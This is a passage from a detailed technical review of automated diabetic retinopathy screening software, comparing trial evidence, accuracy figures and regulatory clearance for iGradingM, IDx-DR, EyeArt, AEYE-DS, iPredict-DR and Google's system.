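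Scotland's screening collaborative then asked for a larger test elsewhere. Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010), in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, processed photographs of 33,535 patients from Glasgow and Fife, using the programme's routine grades as the reference standard. The software cleared 127 patients whom the programme had marked for referral, an early repeat or a direct eye examination. Seven senior ophthalmologists regraded these cases. At least five agreed with the programme in 37 cases, three or four in 27, and at most two in 63. All seven gave the same grade in only 20 cases.

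The audit's published error rate is 0.11%, or 37 of all 33,535 patients. Most of the 33,535 needed only routine recall, so this error could not have happened to them. Of the 4,041 who clearly needed more, the software missed 0.9%. For a patient the software has cleared, the error rate among cleared patients is more useful. The software cleared 12,185 people, of whom 10,835 had no retinopathy and 1,286 had mild disease. About one in 330 of those cleared needed more than routine recall, or one in 190 if the disputed cases count as errors.

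The software removed the need for human grading in 36.3% of the audit's patients, a smaller share than in Grampian. Fleming and colleagues suspect that the difference was due to camera artefacts, which affected eight of the ten cameras. They found no difference in detection between ethnic groups, although only 16 Afro-Caribbean patients needed more than routine recall. Medalytix, the software's supplier, paid for the audit, and three of the investigators expected some payment if Scotland adopted the system. The collaborative decided, based on the results, that Scotland should adopt it.

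### Adding haemorrhage and exudate detectors

The audited version of the grader detected only dots. In *The role of haemorrhage and exudate detection in automated grading*, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010) tested whether adding detectors for larger blot haemorrhages and for exudates would help. They studied 7,586 patients from Grampian, Glasgow and Tayside, deliberately including many with serious disease. Research fellows regraded the photographs, and the lead clinician settled important disagreements between their grades and the screening programme's.

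The expanded software gives each patient a score:

D = Σ aᵢ × max(Lᵢ in the left eye, Lᵢ in the right eye)

Each L is one detector's output, such as the number of microaneurysms or the confidence that exudates are present near the fovea. Each a is a weight, fitted during training to separate patients with more than mild disease from the rest. The formula takes the higher value from the two eyes, so a healthy eye cannot cancel out a diseased one.

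The detector for four or more blot haemorrhages in the upper or lower half of the retina, a sign of advancing disease, ended up with a weight of zero. It worked very well by itself, but it did not improve the score once the other measures were included.

The table shows how many patients the software missed at each grade in the three Scottish studies. At that time, "observable" disease led to a repeat photograph after six months, and "referable" disease led to an appointment with an ophthalmologist.

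| Grade | Grampian: human first readers | Grampian: software | Glasgow and Fife: software | Three centres: dots only | Three centres: added detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild retinopathy | 314 of 1,640 | 232 of 1,640 | 1,286 of 7,964 | 336 of 1,649 | 347 of 1,649 |
| Observable maculopathy | 1 of 76 | 2 of 76 | 3 of 387 | 7 of 102 | 8 of 102 |
| Observable retinopathy | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 180 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
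| Referable maculopathy | 1 of 179 | 5 of 179 | 31 of 1,130 | 45 of 633 | 26 of 633 |
| Referable retinopathy, not proliferative | 1 of 39 | 0 of 39 | 0 of 324 | 5 of 272 | 3 of 272 |
| Proliferative retinopathy | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 193 | 7 of 228 | 6 of 228 |
| Ungradable | 24 of 553 | 1 of 553 | 3 of 1,827 | 9 of 643 | 8 of 643 |

With the added detectors, sensitivity for observable or referable disease rose from 94.9% to 96.6%, and missed cases fell from 64 to 43. Nearly all the improvement was in referable maculopathy. The software still cleared about 49% of the patients with mild or no retinopathy, so the human graders' workload stayed the same. Computing time rose from 120 to 320 seconds per photograph.

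### Can one early lesion stand for the whole disease?

iGradingM never looks for IRMA, venous beading or new vessels. Its design assumes that an eye with these signs almost always has microaneurysms or dot haemorrhages too, so the software can send the patient to a human grader without recognising the dangerous lesion.

The evidence for this is strong outside the macula. In the Glasgow and Fife audit, the software flagged all 697 patients with observable, referable or proliferative retinopathy. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (Goatman, Charnley and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of Medalytix's software on 8,271 screening visits in South London. The software detected all 192 cases of pre-proliferative or proliferative retinopathy, with or without the added detectors. The zero weight for widespread haemorrhages fits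 this pattern, since a detector for a severe sign is redundant if simpler signs already identify the same patients.

The software also missed fewer patients than eyes, because a dot in one eye was enough to flag both. In Grampian, it missed 5.6% of the eyes with observable or referable disease but only 2.1% of the patients. Two of the missed eyes had been graded as having proliferative retinopathy, but doctors who examined them in the clinic found mild retinopathy and collateral vessels from old vein blockages.

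The assumption is weaker at the macula. All seven patients with observable or referable disease whom the software missed in Grampian had maculopathy, five with small exudates and two with a single blot haemorrhage. Under the Scottish rules, one exudate or blot haemorrhage within a disc diameter of the fovea was enough for referral, so a patient could qualify for referral without having any lesion the software was built to find. Fleming and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the 31 cases of referable maculopathy the software missed in the audit.

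Not all of those patients would have needed treatment. The audit cites another Scottish study in which only 13.2% of patients with signs of referable maculopathy received laser treatment. At that rate, about four of the 31 would have received it.

However, false alarms probably hid some failures. The software flagged 49.6% of the audit's patients who had no retinopathy, apparently mostly because it detected microaneurysms that weren't there. It presumably flagged a similar share of patients who had exudates but no detectable microaneurysms, for the same reason. If so, the 31 missed cases are only about half of the patients for whom the assumption failed. Software that made fewer false detections could then miss more maculopathy unless it also checked for exudates.

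The software missed none of the audit's 193 cases of proliferative retinopathy but seven of the 228 in the three-centre study. The different reference standards probably explain much of this gap. The audit relied on the programme's graders to identify the disease, so it could not count a case that they and the software both missed. The three-centre study used a fresh grading, and the programme had graded only 137 of its 228 cases as proliferative. The others were presumably harder to recognise. Fleming and colleagues reviewed the six cases that the expanded software missed and did not consider them clear errors. Even so, about 97% is a safer estimate of sensitivity for proliferative disease than 100%.

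Human graders missed such patients too. In the three-centre study, the screening programme's graders recorded no retinopathy or only mild disease in 67 patients whose reference grade was referable. The software cleared 57 of the referable cases using dots alone and 35 with the added detectors. This comparison favours the software somewhat, because it does only the first reading, and human graders would misgrade some of the patients it passed on to them. In Grampian, the experienced graders at the later stage missed 18 referable cases, and the software missed five.

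### Less sensitive than people on a harder test

Scotland tests its graders on a set of photographs that includes many difficult and referable cases. A panel of seven to nine ophthalmologists decides the correct grades by majority. In the 2024 study, Fleming and colleagues used 744 of these photographs to compare iGradingM with human graders and with a new deep-learning system.

iGradingM caught 93.0% of the photographs that showed any retinopathy or were ungradable, and human graders caught 95.8%. Its specificity was 61.9%, against 75.3% for people. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review therefore judged it less sensitive than human grading. In numbers, the software missed 41 of 583 abnormal or ungradable photographs, and people would have missed about 24 at their average rate.

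This seems to contradict the Grampian study, in which the software was more sensitive than the screening staff, but the two tests differ. Nearly four-fifths of the test photographs were abnormal or ungradable, compared with about a third of the patients in the Glasgow and Fife audit. The software also judged single photographs, without the patient's other eye to compensate for a missed dot. The people were taking a quality test and may have been more careful than in routine work.

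The review also gives results for the whole Scottish pathway, in which people grade whatever iGradingM flags. Specificity rose to 90.0%. Sensitivity stayed almost the same, at 92.8%, because people do not normally see the photographs that the software clears.

The immediate harm is small for most people with retinopathy whom the software wrongly clears. In the audit, 97% of them had only mild disease. These patients would have returned for routine screening anyway, and the UK National Screening Committee notes that missing such cases at the first reading makes little difference to their care. Macdonald and colleagues are concerned only about sight-threatening disease that a system classifies as healthy.

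Scotland changed its policy in 2022 so that people with two consecutive clear screenings can wait two years instead of one for their next screening. iGradingM cleared 16% of the audit's patients with mild retinopathy. If each screening were an independent test, iGradingM would clear about 2.6% of such patients twice in a row. The real figure is probably higher, since a dot that is too faint for the detector one year may well be too faint the next. Some people with early retinopathy could move to the longer interval without anyone having looked at their photographs.

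### A deep-learning successor

Fleming and colleagues built their deep-learning system to do the same job as iGradingM. They drew on records of 179,944 patients from 2006 to 2016, about half of those who attended screening in Scotland. On the quality-test photographs, the new system had higher specificity than iGradingM at the same sensitivity. It also had higher specificity than human graders at the graders' sensitivity.

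Measured against the programme's final grades, the new system detected 89.2% of cases with any retinopathy, 96.6% of those with observable disease and 98.5% of those with referable disease. Its specificity was 77.4%. It wrongly cleared 32,762 screening visits, of which 588 involved observable disease, 348 involved referable disease and the rest, about 97%, involved less serious disease.

The main benefit of the new system would be less work for human graders. It would have sent them 43.8% of screening visits, whereas iGradingM sent them 63.7% of patients in the earlier audit. The new system's sensitivity for referable disease is nearly the same as the 98.1% iGradingM achieved in that audit, although the two sensitivities were measured in different patients.

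The final grades are also an imperfect standard for judging a replacement, because from about 2011 iGradingM presumably supplied the final result for everyone it cleared. If the new system correctly flagged retinopathy that iGradingM had missed, the result would count as a false alarm. If both systems missed it, the result would not count as an error.

Scotland has tested a deep-learning system on its own records as a possible successor to iGradingM, but in March 2026 the UK National Screening Committee still described iGradingM as the system in use. The committee's review left the deep-learning system out of the main comparison because it was not commercially available.

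## The trials behind US clearance: IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS

In Scotland, people read the photographs of every patient the software flags, but the systems authorised by the FDA in the United States work without that second reading. To support this use, the makers of IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), EyeArt and AEYE-DS ran prospective trials in which operators photographed new patients and an outside reading centre decided who had the disease.

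### What the FDA requires

IDx applied to the FDA through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device, because no equivalent of its IDx-DR system was on the market. The FDA granted the request in April 2018 and created a class called "retinal diagnostic software device". Later makers need only show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already in the class.

Section 886.1100 of eCFR's *Title 21*, the online federal code, sets the requirements for the whole class. The maker must test the system under the conditions in which clinics will use it and publish sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, each with a confidence interval. If the analysis uses both eyes of one patient, the maker may not treat them as statistically independent without good reason. The maker must also measure how much results vary between operators and between cameras, train the operators, and define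 in advance which software changes could affect safety or effectiveness.

The code contains no minimum sensitivity or specificity. Each company's trial plan set its own targets, and these differed from system to system.

The labels restrict who may be tested and with what equipment. According to *IDx-DR*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, the system is for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes, no previous diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms. Clinics may use it only with the Topcon NW400 camera. The label carries a warning that the system does not check for glaucoma or any other eye disease. Patients with a positive result need to see an eye specialist, as do those whose photographs remain unreadable after pupil-widening drops, because the cause may be a cataract or advanced retinopathy. EyeArt's label is slightly wider and includes people with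 known mild retinopathy.

The FDA accepted that IDx-DR would miss some disease. It reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, that repeat tests would give further chances to find it, and that patients should still see an eye professional for other conditions. The last safeguard is weak. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye exams, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, and a patient who has just had a clear result has less reason to go.

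### IDx-DR: the trial and its reference standard

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. They excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had ever had a blocked retinal vein or laser treatment, injections or surgery for the retina. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the system and its results until the data were final.

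The operators photographed each eye twice, once centred on the fovea and once on the optic disc. About 65% of participants needed only one round of four photographs, and another 12% needed one or two retries. The remaining 24% needed dilating drops, after which the first new round usually succeeded.

Most of IDx-DR's lesion detectors are neural networks, but its microaneurysm detector is an older design that measures preset features at several scales, closer to the classical detectors of the Retinopathy Online Challenge. The detectors partly overlap, so one may detect a diseased area that another misses. The trial scored only the final combined result, so it did not measure sensitivity for microaneurysms, exudates or any other single lesion.

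For the reference standard, certified photographers widened every participant's pupils and took four stereo pairs of photographs per eye, which together cover more than twice the area that IDx-DR analyses. Stereo pairs also show depth, so a reader can recognise a thickened macula even where there are no exudates. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded each set on the ETDRS scale, and their majority grade became the reference. Readers assessed the OCT scans without knowing the photographic grades, and recorded oedema at the centre of the macula if the central millimetre of the retina was more than 300 microns thick.

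For the headline accuracy figures, readers identified the target condition, even macular oedema, from the photographs alone. On that basis, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. When the investigators added cases of oedema found by OCT, sensitivity fell to 85.9% and specificity stayed the same.

An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study. In that study, experts set the reference standard from the same flat photographs the software read, so neither could find disease outside the frame. Abràmoff and colleagues expected sensitivity to be lower in the trial. They attribute the difference to the wider stereo photographs, the skill of the reference photographers, and a less selected group of patients.

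### The pass marks and the enrichment correction

Abràmoff and colleagues describe the preset endpoints as a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, and IDx-DR's results exceeded both. The formal test was easier to pass because it only required the trial to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%. The interval for specificity, 88.3% to 92.7%, lies entirely above 82.5%.

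In an ordinary group of patients, too few have the disease to estimate sensitivity precisely. Partway through the trial, recruiters therefore began to seek out people with high fasting glucose or an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months) above 9%. This practice, called enrichment, supplied 319 of the 819 people in the main analysis. Among those 319 people, 101 (32%) had the target condition, compared with 97 (19%) of the other 500.

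This kind of recruitment can distort specificity. People with poorly controlled diabetes who fall just short of the target condition probably have microaneurysms more often than other patients, and software can mistake these for more serious disease. IDx-DR correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without the target condition, or 89.5%. The statisticians estimated that specificity would be 90.7% for patients recruited without enrichment. They used logistic regression, which models how the chance of a correct result depends on a person's characteristics, and included enrichment as one of those characteristics. Together with the overall figure of 89.5%, the estimate implies a specificity of about 87% among patients recruited through enrichment.

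The FDA's summary also describes the 87.2% sensitivity as corrected for enrichment, but Abràmoff and colleagues made no such correction. IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198 people with the condition, which is 87.4%. The reported figure is slightly lower because of a statistical adjustment for limited samples, which here amounts to adding half a person to the flagged group and half to the missed group.

The investigators did not correct sensitivity for enrichment because they wanted enrichment to bring in more severe disease. If severe disease is easier to detect, the system's sensitivity would be somewhat lower in ordinary patients. The trial found no significant link between HbA1c and sensitivity, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

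Enrichment also raises the positive predictive value. In the trial, 173 of the 238 people flagged (73%) had the target condition. At the 19% prevalence found among ordinary recruits, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 69%.

### Which patients IDx-DR missed

IDx-DR wrongly cleared 25 people. It flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or above, including all 16 participants with proliferative disease, and 28 of the 29 people whose stereo photographs showed clinically significant macular oedema. One of the 25 therefore had oedema, and the other 24 must have been at level 35, the lowest level that counts as more than mild, without visible oedema. English graders would probably have given most of those 24 R1 and a routine repeat photograph.

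The overall sensitivity combines two quite different figures. IDx-DR flagged 37 of the 38 people with severe or proliferative disease or visible oedema (97%), and 136 of the other 160, who had moderate retinopathy without visible oedema (85%). Everyone it missed in the larger group was at level 35, so sensitivity at that level was presumably below 85%.

Macular oedema was harder to find from photographs. OCT showed it at the centre of the macula in 19 people, but the readers recognised it in only six of them from the stereo photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19. The trial's totals suggest that the ten additional people it flagged had enough other retinal damage to qualify anyway, so the result does not show that the software detected swelling better than the experts did. The totals also suggest that the three people it missed had mild retinopathy or none in the photographs. Three people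 are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern is what one would expect of software that infers swelling from other lesions.

The published results give less detail about the 65 people whom IDx-DR wrongly flagged. Specificity was higher in people over 65, which fits the investigators' suspicion that bright reflections from younger retinas resemble exudates. The software also flagged half of the 26 participants who had drusen (yellow deposits common in older eyes) or thinning of the layer beneath the retina, though some of these people may also have had retinopathy.

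### People without a usable result

Of the 892 participants who completed the trial's procedures, 40 had no complete reference grade. IDx-DR returned "insufficient image quality" for 33 of the remaining 852, so 96.1% received a result. The FDA's summary lists the number of participants with insufficient image quality as 33 in one place and 38 in another, but the difference is too small to matter much.

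Ten of the 33 people with unreadable photographs had the target condition. The main accuracy figures leave out all 33, although clinics following the label would retest or refer such patients. If all 33 counted as referrals, sensitivity would be 88.0% and specificity 86.3%. The investigators also calculated a worst case in which IDx-DR was wrong about all 40 people without a reference grade, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%.

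Of the 73 people left out of the main analysis, nearly half had a cloudy lens or one that the readers could not grade, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the excluded group and 28% of the analysed group. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but when those two shares are compared directly, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand trials. The cause is unclear because the 73 include both people whom IDx-DR could not assess and people whom the reading centre could not grade. Whatever the cause, the finding that accuracy did not differ by race applies only to people who had both a result and a reference grade.

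In a separate test of consistency, operators repeated the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 people, using two cameras. For each of 23 people, every readable set of photographs gave the same result. The other person received one positive result and nine negative ones.

### EyeArt: two results for each eye

EyeArt, made by the Los Angeles company Eyenuk, reports whether each eye has more-than-mild retinopathy and whether it has vision-threatening disease, meaning macular oedema or retinopathy at ETDRS level 53 or higher. The system combines several neural networks. Its developers trained it on 375,000 images and validated it on 250,000, according to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Like IDx-DR, it uses two photographs of each eye, but they are taken with a Canon CR-2 camera.

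The main publication, *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021), describes a trial that enrolled 942 people from 15 primary care, general ophthalmology and retina practices, and 893 of them completed it. The FDA's review, which appears in Innolitics' *EyeArt*, covers only 655 people at 11 sites. Eyenuk had planned the trial before IDx-DR was on the market, and some participants fell outside the group for whom Eyenuk later sought clearance. The review therefore excluded 122 patients of retina practices, 96 people with a recorded history of retinopathy and 24 people under 22. It also excluded 27 people who had not met the original entry criteria and 18 who did not complete the procedures.

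Removing the patients from retina practices makes the results more relevant to screening, because these practices treat many people with advanced disease, which is usually easier to detect.

This trial also used enrichment, but Eyenuk reported the groups separately instead of adjusting the figures with a model. At first, the sites enrolled 235 eligible patients in sequence. Later, they could favour people with long-standing diabetes, insulin treatment or high HbA1c, and they enrolled another 420. The Wisconsin centre again supplied the reference standard. Two graders read wide stereo photographs of each eye, and a more experienced grader settled significant differences. The graders judged macular oedema from those photographs without OCT, so failing to detect swelling that only OCT could reveal did not count as a miss.

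Among people recruited sequentially in primary care, the group closest to ordinary screening, EyeArt flagged all 11 eyes with more-than-mild retinopathy. With so few eyes, the confidence interval for this 100% sensitivity extends down to 74%. The estimate is more precise for the largest group, the 335 people who joined at primary care sites during the enrichment period. EyeArt flagged 92 of their 99 diseased eyes, a sensitivity of 92.9% (87.1% to 97.5%), with a specificity of 85.6% (82.2% to 89.1%). More than a third of this group had type 1 diabetes, compared with 7% of IDx-DR's participants, so it was not typical of primary care either.

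Across all four groups in the FDA's review, EyeArt flagged 168 of 178 eyes with the condition (94%) and cleared 922 of 1,068 without it (86%). These figures count eyes, while IDx-DR's count people, so they aren't directly comparable, though EyeArt appears to have had fewer misses and more false alarms. If a person has disease in both eyes and EyeArt detects it in only one, the per-eye figure includes a miss even though the person would be referred. A false alarm in either eye would also lead to a referral, so the share of healthy people referred is higher than the 14% of healthy eyes flagged, unless false alarms always occur in both eyes together.

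#### With and without dilation

Operators first photographed each eye without drops, then widened the pupil and tried again if EyeArt could not read the photographs. About 87% of eyes in the FDA's review gave a readable result on the first undilated attempt, and the share rose to about 97% with further attempts and drops. Undilated photographs failed more often at ophthalmology sites, whose patients were about nine years older on average. Pupils tend to shrink and lenses to cloud with age, which probably explains much of the difference.

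Accuracy without drops was high in the eyes that EyeArt could read. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision threatening diabetic retinopathy* reports 96% sensitivity for more-than-mild retinopathy in undilated eyes, and says the undilated results exceeded the trial's targets of 90% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Dilation therefore helped in this trial mainly by producing a result for more people.

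#### Vision-threatening disease

In the FDA's review, EyeArt's second result identified 38 of the 41 eyes with vision-threatening disease (93%). It missed one of nine such eyes in the sequential ophthalmology group and two of 24 in the enriched primary care group. A patient with a missed eye might still have been referred, because EyeArt could have reported more-than-mild retinopathy in the same eye or found disease in the other.

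EyeArt reported vision-threatening disease in 125 eyes, and the reading centre confirmed it in 38 of them (30%). The share is low mostly because only about 3% of the eyes had such disease. Some of the other 87 eyes may have had moderate retinopathy and needed a referral anyway, but a clinic that used this result to book urgent appointments would book many unnecessary ones.

EyeArt's results varied more on repeat photographs than IDx-DR's. In a separate study of 62 people, EyeArt gave the same result for more-than-mild retinopathy in about 94% of eyes when the same operator took two sets of photographs. When three operators photographed the same eyes, all three results agreed for about 90%.

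### AEYE-DS: one photograph per eye

AEYE-DS needs only one photograph of each eye, centred on the macula. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report the three studies behind its two clearances. Most of these researchers work for AEYE Health, which makes the system.

The first study screened 531 people at seven sites in the US and one in Israel between October 2020 and November 2021, using the same tabletop camera as IDx-DR. In the second, operators also photographed 317 of these participants with a handheld camera, the Optomed Aurora. The third tested the handheld camera on a new group of 365 people at five US sites in 2023. The paper's title refers to "over 1,200 patients", but this total counts the 317 twice, and about 900 different people took part.

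The methods closely followed those of the IDx-DR trial, with novice operators, drops after three failed attempts, and a reading centre that used wide stereo photographs and OCT. The exclusions were also similar, with pregnancy and a history of angle-closure glaucoma added. (In people prone to this kind of glaucoma, widening the pupil can cause a dangerous rise in eye pressure.)

In the tabletop study, AEYE-DS had a sensitivity of 93.0% (83.3% to 97.2%) and a specificity of 91.4% (88.2% to 93.7%). It flagged 53 of the 57 people with more-than-mild retinopathy and cleared 370 of the 405 people without it. In each of the three studies, the system flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or above, so the four people it missed here were all below that level.

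The data do not establish Dvey-Aharon and colleagues' conclusion that AEYE-DS is more sensitive than IDx-DR (93% against 86% to 87%). The AEYE-DS estimate comes from only 57 participants with the disease, so its confidence interval is wide and overlaps most of the interval for IDx-DR. The two systems were also tested on different people, so the gap could be due to differences in how severe or obvious the disease was. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same patients.

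#### What the second photograph adds

A 45-degree photograph centred on the macula usually includes the optic disc near one edge but leaves out much of the retina on the nasal side of the disc, which a disc-centred photograph would show. AEYE-DS cannot detect lesions there. Its reference standard did cover that area, so disease visible only there would have counted as a miss. The high sensitivity suggests that few participants had more-than-mild disease confined to that area, but 57 cases are too few to show how often this happens in a large screening programme.

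Fewer photographs also mean fewer chances of failure. If each photograph had an independent 99% chance of being readable, a set of four would be fully readable in 96% of people and a set of two in 98%. Failures are not actually independent, since a cataract spoils every photograph of the same eye. Even so, AEYE-DS returned a result for 99.1% of people in the tabletop study, compared with 96.1% for IDx-DR on the same model of camera. Only 12% needed drops, about half the share in the IDx-DR trial. A less demanding quality check may explain part of these differences, and Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say the system can analyse photographs of mediocre quality.

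The 99.1% excludes some participants. The published percentages imply that the accuracy analysis covered 462 people, while the study reports baseline details for 517. Most of the other 55 apparently lacked a usable comparison with the reference standard.

#### What the handheld camera changes

A handheld camera is cheaper and smaller than a tabletop one, so clinics can use it in more places, but it is harder to keep steady and aim. AEYE-DS showed no clear loss of accuracy with it. Sensitivity was 92% (79% to 97%) in the second study and 93% (80% to 97%) in the third, and specificity was 94% (90% to 96%) and 89% (85% to 92%), respectively. About 90% of people needed no drops, and 99% received a result.

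The evidence for the handheld camera is less certain than for the tabletop one. The company had set goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. In the tabletop study, both confidence intervals lie entirely above these goals. In both handheld studies, the interval for sensitivity extends below 82%, and in the third study the interval for specificity also extends below 87%. Results from the handheld camera also depended slightly more on the operator. In tests on about 20 people per camera, different operators obtained the same result 95% of the time with the handheld camera and 98% with the tabletop one.

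The labels name a specific camera for good reason, because success with one handheld camera does not carry over to another. The makers of IDx-DR tested a version called LumineticsGo with the RetinaVue 700, which also takes one photograph per eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that these photographs have less contrast and show less of the retina than those from the tabletop procedure. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues cite LumineticsGo's sensitivity as 81% and its specificity as 82%. Its sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was only 77%, so it also missed cases more severe than the mildest referable ones.

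AEYE-DS had a lower positive predictive value than IDx-DR, despite similar specificity. Of the people it flagged, 60% had the target condition in the tabletop study and 53% in the third study. The difference between the two systems is largely due to prevalence, which was 12% in the tabletop study and 24% in the enriched IDx-DR trial. The AEYE-DS figures are probably closer to what a primary care clinic would see.

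### Later clearances and use in the United States

Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight FDA authorisations in this class between April 2018 and July 2026. Seven cover IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, including updated software and, for AEYE-DS, the handheld camera. Updates do not improve every measure. Version 2.3 of IDx-DR, cleared in 2022, returned a result for 95.2% of submissions, compared with 96.4% for version 2.0, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

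The eighth authorisation was for a fourth system, iPredict-DR, made by the New York company iHealthScreen. The FDA (2026) cleared it on 2 July for use with the iCare DRSPlus camera and two photographs per eye. The main analysis covered 871 of the 922 people enrolled in the trial. Sensitivity was 85.6% (80.3% to 89.7%) and specificity was 91.8% (89.4% to 93.6%). The software could read the photographs of 99.1% of people.

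Unusually, the analysis behind these figures counted a person as having the disease if the reading centre could not grade their reference photographs, unless iPredict-DR could not read its own photographs either. A healthy person with ungradable reference photographs would therefore count as a missed case if the software gave a negative result, and as a correct detection if it gave a positive one. The rule could have raised or lowered the reported sensitivity, which makes it hard to compare with that of the other systems.

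Adoption in the US has been slow. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (Shah, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of nearly five million people with diabetes. Only 0.09% of eye examinations used AI-assisted screening, according to a news report on the study, *Doctors rarely use AI assisted screening to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

The FDA's public safety record for this class of device, *TPLC*, contains one adverse event report, from 2025, which involved glaucoma and raised eye pressure. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few people have used the systems, and when retinopathy is found months or years after a negative result, neither the patient nor the doctor may connect the two.

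### The three systems side by side

The target condition for all three systems is more-than-mild retinopathy. EyeArt's accuracy figures come from the largest group in its FDA review, the 335 people who enrolled at primary care sites during the enrichment period. The handheld column shows results from the 2023 study.

| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS, tabletop | AEYE-DS, handheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
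| Sites | 10 primary care practices | 15 primary care and eye care practices (11 in the FDA's review) | 7 in the US, 1 in Israel | 5 in the US |
| People enrolled or screened | 900 | 942 (655 in the FDA's review) | 531 | 365 |
| Main exclusions | Known retinopathy, visual symptoms, past retinal treatment | In the FDA's review: recorded retinopathy, age under 22, retina-practice patients | As for IDx-DR, plus pregnancy | As for IDx-DR, plus pregnancy |
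| Photographs per eye | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pupil-widening drops | After three failed attempts | If undilated photographs were unreadable | After three failed attempts | After three failed attempts |
| Reference standard | Wide stereo photographs; OCT in a second analysis | Wide stereo photographs | Wide stereo photographs and OCT | Wide stereo photographs and OCT |
| Unit of analysis | Person | Eye | Person | Person |
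| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 92.9% (87.1% to 97.5%) | 93.0% (83.3% to 97.2%) | 93% (80% to 97%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 85.6% (82.2% to 89.1%) | 91.4% (88.2% to 93.7%) | 89% (85% to 92%) |
| Result obtained | 96.1% of people | 96.8% of eyes | 99.1% of people | 99% of people |
| More serious disease missed | None at level 43 or above | 2 of 24 eyes not reported as vision-threatening | None at level 43 or above | None at level 43 or above |

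## Google's system in India and Thailand

Google's Automated Retinal Disease Assessment (ARDA) had no FDA authorisation as of July 2026, but it has screened several hundred times as many people as any of the American trials enrolled. It has a CE mark, the European approval for medical devices, which Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* dates to 2018. Most of its known use has been in Tamil Nadu, in southern India. Published studies cover a laboratory test in 2016, then its use in clinics in Thailand, and later a check on its routine use in India.

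### The laboratory test of 2016

Gulshan and colleagues trained the original software on photographs whose lesions had not been marked. The software averages the scores of ten networks and gives four yes-or-no results for each photograph: moderate or worse retinopathy, severe or worse retinopathy, signs of macular oedema, and image quality good enough for grading.

The American test set had 8,788 readable photographs, 683 of them referable. At the stricter of its two operating thresholds (90.3% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity), the software missed 66 referable photographs and wrongly flagged 150 others. The more lenient threshold (97.5% sensitivity, 93.4% specificity), which Gulshan and colleagues intended for screening, implies about 17 missed and 535 wrongly flagged. That is about eight more false alarms for each extra referable photograph caught. Results on a French collection, Messidor-2,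 were similar.

These figures all exclude photographs that the ophthalmologists could not fully grade, which made up 12% of the American set. A second analysis counted unreadable photographs as referable, as most clinics would. Specificity at the lenient threshold then fell from 93.4% to 84.0%, presumably because the software rejected many photographs of healthy eyes that the doctors could read. Only three of the 1,748 photographs in the French collection were unreadable, so a test on that collection alone would not have revealed this drop.

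The software was less sensitive to severe disease than to referable disease as a whole. At the stricter threshold, it labeled only 84.0% of the photographs with severe or proliferative retinopathy "severe or worse". An eye that doesn't get this label can still be referred if the software finds moderate disease, and the later Indian results depend heavily on such referrals.

The reference standard was a majority vote among ophthalmologists, who often disagreed. All eight agreed on 85.6% of the non-referable American photographs but on only 19.6% of the referable ones. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that software judged this way may perform worse on subtle signs that most doctors would overlook. They also do not know which features of a photograph the network uses.

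Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, ran Google's software on stored photographs of 7,517 people from Thailand's national screening programme. Its sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 96.9% and its specificity was 95.6%, according to a comparison in Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. Sensitivity was lower in two groups of newly photographed Indian patients, at 88.9% and 92.1%.

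The same comparison includes a Thai study of two successive screenings. Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema) fell from 95.0% at the first to 90.1% at the second. A first screening removes many of the obvious cases, so the cases found at the next one are probably newer and have fainter signs. Sensitivity may therefore be lower in a programme that has run for years than in a test on people who have never been screened.

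### What happened in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry aims to screen 60% of those people each year. Nurses take the photographs, and eye doctors elsewhere read them.

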